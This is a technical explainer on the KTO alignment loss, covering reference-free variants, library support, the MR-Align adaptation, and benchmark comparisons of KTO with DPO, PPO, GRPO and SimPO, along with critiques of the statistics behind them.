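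KTO could avoid this computation by estimating the reference point from the real prompt-answer pairs, whose log ratios it has already calculated. Ethayarajh and colleagues decided against this because the answers in feedback data are often deliberately good or bad examples, with unusually large rewards. They allow the reference point to be set to zero after SFT on the same desirable answers, which brings KTO back to eight units. If the reference model's log-probabilities are calculated in advance, training takes six units per pair for DPO and eight for KTO, and the saving grows with each further pass over the data.

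PPO also needs these passes, plus passes through the critic and reward model, and it has to generate new answers throughout training. Generation made online training many times slower in the humanline experiments, so KTO's mismatched pairs add little computation by comparison. Hugging Face's example run, which trains a model with half a billion parameters on about 14,000 examples, takes roughly 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.

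### KTO without a reference model

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version of KTO with no reference model. They assume that the missing model would give every possible answer the same probability. That probability then cancels when the loss subtracts the reference point, which leaves

$$r_\theta(x,y)-z_0=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\big].$$

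The average on the right is the negative of the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. (The paper subtracts the entropy, but the algebra requires adding it.) An answer now counts as a gain if it is more probable than the policy's answers are on average.

Standard KTO starts every answer at the reference point, but without a reference model a long answer can start far below it. If each token has a log-probability of about −1 nat and the policy's typical answer has 100 tokens, a good answer of 140 tokens starts 40 nats below the reference point. With $\beta=0.1$, its gradient factor is only 7% of the maximum, so by this formula the answer would have little effect on training from the first step.

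The variant still did fairly well on Zephyr-SFT. The table also includes ORPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a reference model:

| Benchmark | Standard KTO | KTO without a reference model | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.6 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.9 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| BBH | 52.6 | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| TydiQA | 31.2 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
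| Average | 39.9 | 38.8 | 35.7 |

The paper says the variant "strictly outperforms" ORPO, but ORPO did better on TydiQA and equally well on HumanEval. Changing the variant's weight for good answers from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 also lowered its GSM8K and BBH scores by several points. Calculating the reference log-probabilities in advance saves the same memory without this sensitivity, so it is usually the better choice.

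### Software support

KTO's place in TRL has become more secure. TRL 1.0, which Hugging Face released in March 2026, covered more than 75 training methods but promised stability for only a few, including SFT, DPO and GRPO. KTO was not one of them, though Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) listed it among the next candidates. By version 1.11.0, according to Hugging Face's package page, *TRL*, developers could import the KTO trainer from the main library, where the stable trainers are, and start it with a single command. The trainer also handles models that call external tools or take images as input.

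In Hugging Face's comparison of nine training libraries, only TRL and LLaMA-Factory offer KTO, and LLaMA-Factory uses TRL's implementation. Ludwig, which the comparison doesn't include, also has a KTO trainer. Oumi, another training platform, has a class for KTO datasets but marks it as experimental.

KTO can be used as usual with a vision-language model, which takes images as input but outputs text, because the loss can use the probability of that text. Diffusion-based image generators would need a change to the loss as well as the data format. A diffusion model turns noise into an image over many steps and gives no explicit probability for the result, so there is no log ratio to put into the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues list human-aware losses for such models as future work.

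### MR-Align and factual reasoning

*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model sometimes reaches the right answer while reasoning but then gives a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues labelled their training examples automatically. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions with its reasoning mode on and off, and checked both answers against a key. They labelled the reasoning good if only the answer with reasoning was correct, and bad if only the answer without it was correct. They kept examples that gave the same result in three rounds of sampling, and after filtering by length they had 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones. No question has both a good and a bad example, so the data contain no preference pairs for DPO. KTO suits the data because it doesn't need pairs.

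They then divided each piece of reasoning into segments, and language models assigned every segment one or two of 15 types, such as retrieval, comparison or self-verification. From these types they estimated how often each kind of segment follows each other kind in the good examples, in the bad examples and in all examples together. MR-Align uses these frequencies to weight the tokens in KTO's implied reward:

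$$\hat r_\theta=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reasoning}}w_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|c_t)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a|c_a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a|c_a)}.$$

Here $y_a$ is the final answer and $c_a$ is everything before it. The weight $w_t$ is the frequency of the current transition among examples with the same label, divided by its frequency among all examples. It must stay between 0.37 and 2.72. The rest of the loss is the same as in ordinary KTO.

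Suppose retrieval follows problem framing 30% of the time in good examples and 10% in bad ones, or about 24% overall. Tokens in that retrieval segment get a weight of 1.26 in a good example and 0.42 in a bad one, so training strongly reinforces this transition when the reasoning succeeds and hardly discourages it when the reasoning fails.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, and then on SciQ, a set of science questions:

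| Model | Before training | SFT | KTO | MR-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1; 67.1 | 34.4; 68.2 | 35.5; 69.3 | 37.3; 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9; 68.4 | 28.5; 65.8 | 29.2; 66.5 | 31.0; 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.9; 13.6 | 10.9; 36.1 | 8.5; 28.5 | 12.8; 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B | 14.0; 52.4 | 14.1; 53.0 | 13.5; 53.6 | 15.0; 54.4 |

MR-Align did best in every row. For Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open, it also reduced the paper's measure of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer from 9.9% to 7.2%, while plain KTO reduced it to 8.7%. The gains over KTO are mostly between 1 and 5 points, and each comes from a single reported score. Plain KTO made Qwen3-4B slightly worse on both tests. The large gains for the DeepSeek model are probably partly due to format, since a model that scores 2.9% on exact matches may be giving many correct answers in the wrong form.

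Better reasoning also can't supply facts the model lacks. Giving the untrained Qwen3-8B web search results raised its NQ-Open score from 34.1 to 62.8, and adding MR-Align raised it to 64.2. On LongFact, which checks the claims in long answers, this model scored 85.0 with SFT and 83.3 with MR-Align.

It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the psychology-inspired categories. When Wang and colleagues allowed only one type per segment, the NQ-Open score fell to 35.3, about the same as plain KTO. A further test could assign the same weights to segments at random, to separate the effect of the categories from that of uneven weighting.

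The experiment also shows a limit of KTO's rule that good examples should have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the weight on good examples at 1 and varied the weight on bad ones:

| Weight on bad examples | Total good weight divided by total bad weight | NQ-Open | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 36.3 | 69.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.88 | 36.5 | 70.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 37.3 | 70.7 |
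| 2.0 | 1.13 | 31.7 | 67.4 |
| 2.2 | 1.02 | 32.0 | 68.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 32.1 | 67.1 |

The best setting was at the edge of the recommended range. A weight of 2.0, well inside the range, left the model worse on NQ-Open than before training, while 1.0 and 1.2, both outside it, worked well. The transition weights may explain this. Good examples make up 69% of the data and so dominate the overall frequencies, which keeps their transition weights below roughly 1.44, while those in bad examples can reach the cap of 2.72. MR-Align can therefore amplify updates against bad reasoning more than updates towards good reasoning. A developer who changes KTO's reward in this way should tune the label weights again.

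### Use by developers

Public information about Hugging Face's TRL library contains little about which released models used KTO. On the library's package page, Hugging Face notes that DPO helped train Llama 3 and that GRPO helped train DeepSeek's R1, but it lists no model for KTO. The library's 3 million monthly downloads don't help identify such models, because they cover every method it offers, and Hugging Face says that most deployments are private. KTO's move into the main library is a modest sign of demand, since Hugging Face promotes methods by weighing how much people use them against the work of maintaining them.

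## How KTO compares with DPO and PPO in experiments

The evidence on how well KTO works comes mainly from published experiments, because little is public about which released models used it. In most of these experiments, models trained with KTO do better at school mathematics than models trained with DPO. Results on open-ended chat are mixed, and which method does better can depend on how the researchers tuned each one.

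### The original results

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the seven Pythia and Llama models from their test of human-aware losses, with the same GPT-4 judge. When both methods followed SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO had a higher win rate on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity before a difference appears. Size alone can't explain the results, though, because the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and the smallest Llama model has 7 billion.

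At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO was the only method tested that did about as well alone as it did after SFT. Models trained with DPO but without SFT gave much longer answers, rambling and inventing whole conversations. KTO left the average length roughly unchanged. GPT-4 was instructed to consider conciseness when judging the answers, so DPO's rambling probably accounts for part of KTO's lead in these runs.

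The same fault can persist after SFT. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for television shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. After SFT and KTO, the model recommends *Narcos*, *Sons of Anarchy* and *Better Call Saul*. After SFT and DPO, it writes asterisks where the titles should be, then continues the conversation by itself, making up the user's next questions.

A second set of experiments used the same model, Zephyr-SFT, and the same data as the tests of KTO's value function:

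| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | +0.4 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | +13.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | +0.8 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | +8.5 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | −5.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | +4.7 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | +3.8 |

The GSM8K result is the most striking, especially as ORPO scored only 36.5, but it is less precise than it looks. The scores are in half-point steps, which suggests that they come from only 200 of the test's 1,319 questions. If so, the 95% interval for KTO's 13.5-point advantage runs from about 4 to 23 points. The paper's later scores for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 don't follow the half-point pattern and are consistent with the full test.

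KTO's gains over DPO were not consistent across benchmarks. Its average lead falls from 3.8 points to 1.8 without GSM8K, and DPO leads by 5 points on TydiQA.

### Human judges

Ethayarajh and colleagues also paid for human judgments of two Mistral-7B models that they had trained on OpenAssistant, one with KTO and one with DPO. They drew 256 conversations from the test set and had each model write the assistant's next reply. Workers at an annotation company then chose between that reply and the SFT target. After the workers skipped questions that needed expertise, such as coding, 214 comparisons remained for each model:

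| Judge | KTO | DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% (±5.3) | 62.1% (±5.7) | 10.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% (±3.6) | 60.0% (±3.7) | 5.2 points |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The gap was significant with human judges but not with GPT-4. This is good evidence that people preferred the KTO model's answers more often, at least on this dataset, although the workers never compared the two models' answers directly.

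The evidence that people see a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 does is weaker. The human gap exceeds GPT-4's by 5.6 points, which is only about one standard error. People and GPT-4 also often disagreed about individual answers, making the same choice in 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO ones. Two judges choosing independently at the rates in the table would agree about 57% and 52% of the time, respectively.

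### The same experiment with different tuning

Meng and colleagues (2024), in *SimPO*, tested nine alignment methods, including KTO and DPO. One of their four settings nearly repeats the Zephyr-SFT experiment. It starts with Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, uses one pass over UltraFeedback, and has GPT-4 Turbo judge AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length correction, followed by the GSM8K score:

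| Experiment | SFT only | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 6.4; 39.0 | 7.8; 40.0 | 12.5; 53.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | 6.2; 28.1 | 12.5; 21.8 | 9.1; 38.5 |

The win rates before alignment are almost identical, but the winner on AlpacaEval 2 differs between the two rows. KTO leads by a wide margin on GSM8K in both. The 16.8-point gap in the second row was measured on the full test, with a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points, so it is much more certain than the original result.

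The biggest known difference between the experiments is tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for both methods. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and three values of $\beta$ for both DPO and KTO. DPO's win rate in their experiment was 4.7 points higher, so the original comparison may have used a weak version of DPO.

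Meng and colleagues' search may in turn have been too narrow for KTO. Their highest learning rate was a fifth of the $5\times10^{-6}$ that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. They also used batches of 128 instead of 32, so each pass over the data had a quarter as many updates. Fewer, smaller updates could easily have left KTO undertrained. Nobody has shown that this happened, and a much higher rate could have done harm, since Hugging Face advises staying near $10^{-6}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

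Newer work still often uses KTO's default settings. For example, *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) sets $\beta=0.1$ and both label weights to 1.

### Chat benchmarks across four models

The other three settings in the comparison by Meng and colleagues mostly favour DPO on chat. For the two models that were already instruction-tuned, they replaced UltraFeedback's answers with new ones. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, a separate ranking model scored them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-controlled, and each cell gives DPO and then KTO:

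| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 15.1; 13.1 | 10.4; 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8; 24.5 | 16.3; 17.9 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 18.2; 14.2 | 15.9; 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3; 33.1 | 32.6; 26.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 1 to 2 points. Chance could explain either Mistral gap by itself, but it is unlikely to explain the 7.2-point gap on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or DPO's lead in all four comparisons. DPO also beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

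SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed, beat both DPO and KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting, with scores from 21.5 to 44.7. Its extra hyperparameter gave it up to 48 hyperparameter combinations to choose from, compared with 12 each for DPO and KTO. Having more combinations to choose from makes a high score more likely, although a lead this large probably has other causes too.

### Why KTO tends to do better at mathematics

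Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral-7B models on UltraFeedback from three starting points, again at DPO's default learning rate. The next table combines their GSM8K scores with those of Meng and colleagues:

| Experiment and starting model | Before alignment | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues, Mistral-7B after SFT | 26.8 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
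| Saeidi and colleagues, Mistral-7B without SFT | – | 36.0 | 42.2 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 33.6 | 38.3 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-7B after SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

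KTO leads in six of the seven rows, but a lead over DPO does not always mean that KTO improved the model. KTO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mathematics score by nearly 12 points and led only because DPO lowered it by 19. A developer who mainly needed mathematics from that model would have done better not to train it further.

Meng and colleagues offer one explanation for such drops in performance. A preference loss can widen the margin between two answers without making the preferred one more probable. This is especially harmful in mathematics, where a right solution and a wrong one may differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Lowering the probability of the wrong solution also lowers the probability of most of the tokens in the right one.

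Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 nats and that of the rejected answer by 13. The margin has grown by 10 nats, so with $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, and the gradient weight on both answers has dropped to 54% of its initial value. KTO evaluates the two answers separately. With the reference point at zero, its loss on the preferred answer has risen from 0.50 to 0.57, and the gradient weight for raising that answer's probability is still 98% of its maximum.

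The scores on Mistral-7B after SFT fit this account fairly well. Four of the methods Meng and colleagues tested depend only on the margin, and they scored between 18 and 27 on GSM8K. Four others add an SFT term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability. Three of these scored between 33 and 42, but the fourth, RRHF, scored only 4.8. KTO scored 38.5, within the range of the other three. On Llama-3-8B after SFT, all four methods with the SFT term scored between 44 and 50, while KTO scored 39.0, almost the same as DPO. Treating good answers separately seems to help KTO, but less reliably than adding an SFT term helps the other methods.

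Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, make the same diagnosis of DPO and SimPO, and call the falling probability of good answers "unlearning". Their method also includes a term that raises the preferred answer's probability. They describe KTO as matching or exceeding preference-based methods, but they tested only DPO, SimPO and their own method, so their results don't show whether KTO avoids unlearning.

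### Where the training answers come from

The two rows for Mistral-7B-Instruct have different winners, although both studies used UltraFeedback's prompts. Saeidi and colleagues trained on the dataset's original answers, which other models wrote, and DPO scored 33.6. Meng and colleagues trained on answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct itself, and DPO scored 40.3. KTO scored nearly the same in both studies, at 38.3 and 38.8.

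This pattern suggests that DPO does worse than KTO when the model being trained did not generate the training answers itself. The evidence is not conclusive, because the studies also differed in batch size and tuning. A simple check would be to train models with each method on both sets of answers, using the same settings.

Saeidi and colleagues' results also support the original claim about skipping SFT. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B trained with KTO alone scored about as well as the model after SFT, while DPO alone scored lower. Their broader conclusion that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods in all three scenarios is overstated. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, KTO and DPO both scored 7.51 on MT-Bench, IPO scored 7.60, and DPO was slightly better on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

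A misprint also makes one of KTO's leads look larger. The paper gives DPO's average on seven reasoning benchmarks as 65.64, but the scores in that row average 68.29. KTO's average is 68.83, so its lead is about 0.5 points rather than 3.2.

### Judges and answer length

Whether DPO or KTO scores higher can depend on the judge, even when the answers stay the same. On MT-Bench, Meng and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 score every model. For Llama-3-8B after SFT, GPT-4 Turbo gave DPO 6.5 and KTO 6.3, while GPT-4 gave DPO 7.7 and KTO 7.8. The order also reversed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, probably because it has only 80 questions and scores each answer by itself.

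*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar problem with Arena-Hard. Its results differed markedly from those of Meng and colleagues, which it attributes to using GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Scores from the two papers therefore shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

Judges also tend to reward length, and the Arena-Hard scores in these experiments are not corrected for it. Meng and colleagues noticed that CPO, a relative of DPO, sometimes beat SimPO there while writing answers 50% longer on average. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length shrinks DPO's lead over KTO from 3.4 points to 2.0 on Mistral-7B after SFT, but increases it from 6.1 to 7.2 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Long answers are therefore not the main reason for DPO's advantage on chat.

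Instability can also affect results. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compares SFT, DPO and KTO as safety training for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and reports unstable rewards and gradients with KTO. The paper hypothesizes that the reference point makes the loss saturate at the wrong level, and it introduces a variant, KTO-S, to address this. Jung and colleagues also traced KTO's weaker results to the reference point.

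### DPO against PPO

The KTO paper tested only an offline version of PPO. Several studies compare standard, online PPO with DPO, and their results give some idea of how well KTO would have to perform to beat online PPO.

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, identified a weakness of DPO with a small example. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and never writes C, and the only feedback is that A is better than B. DPO's loss is at its minimum once B's probability is zero, even if A's probability also falls. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes A. PPO cannot end up with the first policy, because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

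KTO's loss does distinguish these policies. With $\beta=0.1$ and the reference point at zero, the loss on A is 0.54 under the policy that mostly writes C and 0.48 under the policy that always writes A. The difference is small, and KTO does not penalize C directly, so it only reduces this weakness.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Separate evaluation models, which played no part in training, scored the answers:

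| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, four rounds on newly generated answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Training DPO on newly generated answers closed its safety gap with PPO, which suggests that the gap had more to do with old data than with the loss. A gap in helpfulness remained. On Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. When DPO used newly generated answers, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%.

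PPO's results depend heavily on how well researchers implement it. On the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut a model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. A comparison with the basic version would therefore have favoured almost any alternative.

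Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference between the methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Their reported GSM8K scores also move in steps of 0.5, so small differences in mathematics should be read as cautiously as those in the KTO paper.

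The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 with conversations from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. That 9.5-point gap is more than 13 times PPO's average advantage over DPO. A developer with a weak dataset would probably gain more from replacing it than from changing the loss.

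### KTO against PPO and GRPO

It would be a mistake to rank KTO against PPO by combining these results with the comparisons between KTO and DPO, since they involve different models, data and judges. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested all of them on the same three instruction-tuned models. They trained adapters on versions of UltraFeedback suited to each method, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the results on MT-Bench:

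| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |

KTO scored slightly below the untrained model every time, and no method in the table improved any model by more than 0.12. If scores for single answers typically vary by 2 to 3 points, an average over 80 of them has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3. These gaps are therefore too small to show which loss is better, though a benchmark with more questions might have distinguished the methods.

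Tuning is again a concern, because ORPO lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12, a drop that does not appear in other studies of ORPO and may come from the settings. The paper's section on alignment also doesn't name the reward model used for PPO and GRPO, although reward quality limits how well either method can perform.

Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using the models' internal activations. The classifiers worked best after KTO and also improved after GRPO, but they got worse after DPO on Llama and Qwen. Haldar and colleagues also found better-separated representations after KTO than after DPO. Better separation did not reliably produce better answers in either study.

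Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to loss aversion, which they say puts more weight on rejected answers. But they trained with TRL, which sets both label weights to 1 by default, so KTO would have weighted accepted and rejected answers equally unless they changed the settings. A more likely cause is that KTO treats each answer separately, or that its loss is bounded.

The humanline experiments also directly compared online versions of KTO and GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, GRPO scored higher with the length correction, and KTO scored slightly higher without it.

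### Results by study

The table lists the main comparisons, with differences in the units of each measure. "AlpacaEval 2" means the length-controlled win rate.

| Study | Models | Measure | Winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Llama 7B and 30B, no SFT | Win rate, GPT-4 judge | KTO over DPO | Significant at both sizes |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr-SFT | GSM8K | KTO over DPO | 13.5 |
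| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr-SFT | TydiQA | DPO over KTO | 5.3 |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Win rate, human judges | KTO over DPO | 10.8 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B, three starting points | GSM8K | KTO over DPO | 4.1 to 6.1 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | MT-Bench | Tie between KTO and DPO | 0 |
| Meng and colleagues | Four models, 7B and 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | DPO over KTO | 2.0 to 7.2 |
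| Meng and colleagues | Four models, 7B and 8B | GSM8K | KTO over DPO on three | 0.3 to 16.8; DPO ahead by 1.5 on the fourth |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | DPO over KTO | 2.6 and 2.7 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Three models, 3B and 4B | MT-Bench | DPO over KTO on two, tie on one | 0.11 and 0.14 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Three models, 3B and 4B | MT-Bench | PPO over KTO on two | 0.09 and 0.24; KTO ahead by 0.08 on the third |
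| Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct, online | AlpacaEval 2 | GRPO over KTO | 2.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Direct comparison, GPT-4 judge | PPO over DPO | 42% against 30% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Average of 11 benchmarks | PPO over DPO | 0.7 |
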